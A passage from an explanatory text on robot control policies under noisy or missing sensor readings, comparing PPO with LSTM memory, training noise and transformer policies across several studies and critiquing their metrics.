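Here h̃ₜ is a new value that the network calculates from the current reading and its previous hidden state. If h̃ₜ were the reading itself and uₜ were always 0.2, this would be the low-pass filter above. But the network also calculates a new uₜ at every step, so it can learn to give a reading less weight when it is unlikely to be accurate, much as a Kalman filter does. The network needs no explicit model of the robot or the noise, but it has to learn how both behave from experience.

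Rodić compared ordinary PPO with three variants, one with memory, one with training noise and one with both. The memory was a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, another recurrent type, with a hidden state of ten numbers. Rodić trained each variant five times for 100,000 steps on pole balancing and on a highway driving task, and tested each policy for 100 episodes per noise level. The table gives the average return of PPO with memory minus that of ordinary PPO:

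| Test noise σ | Pole balancing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | – |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

Memory made performance worse at low noise and better at high noise on both tasks, but the pole-balancing result is hard to interpret. Without noise, ordinary PPO scored close to the maximum of 500, while the version with memory scored only about 270 on a task that does not need memory. The memory version had probably not finished learning. It scored about 290 at σ = 0.5, so its return was low but nearly constant.

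This also affected the ranking, because Rodić summarized each sweep by the area under the curve divided by the noise-free return. A policy therefore scores well if its return starts low and stays there as noise increases. PPO with memory ranked first on pole balancing by this measure.

On the highway task, ordinary PPO's return fell from about 30 to about 10 at σ = 0.5. Adding memory alone raised the return at that noise level to about 14, but training noise helped more, and both variants that used it scored more than 18. The thesis's results section gives the combination of memory and training noise as the best variant overall, while its conclusion gives training noise alone. The thesis also lists the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another.

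The type of memory can matter as well. In *When Sensors Fail* (March 2026), Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues trained PPO with a memoryless network and with six kinds of network that use past readings. The paper's subtitle uses "sensor drift" to mean sensors that drop out and return, not a slowly changing bias. Sensors failed in three groups, and about 60% of the readings were available on average. The policy received zeros in place of missing readings, along with information about which ones were missing.

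The tasks were HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with eight training runs for each combination of network and task. With all sensors working, the memoryless network often did best. With missing sensors, a *transformer* had the highest median return on every task. A transformer receives a list of recent observations and learns which to use at each step. The recurrent networks seldom beat the memoryless one, and then only slightly.

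Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that gaps in the readings disrupt a recurrent network's hidden state, whereas a transformer can skip the gaps and use earlier readings directly. However, *MEMBOT* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which recurrent policies with LSTM memory outperformed both memoryless policies and classical filters when sensors dropped out.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the average loss from missing readings. The limit is proportional to how often each sensor is down and to how strongly the policy responds to its readings, so lower gains reduce it. But the calculation assumes that the policy acts only on the current observation, so it cannot explain why the transformer did better than the recurrent networks.

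The outages in these tests were also very short. A failed group had a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so its average outage lasted 1.1 steps, and a group was missing for three steps in a row less than 1% of the time. A memoryless policy whose software repeated the last valid reading might have done nearly as well as the transformer, but the comparison did not include one. With Gaussian noise, by contrast, every reading arrives but is inexact, so the policy has to average several readings instead of looking up a single good one.
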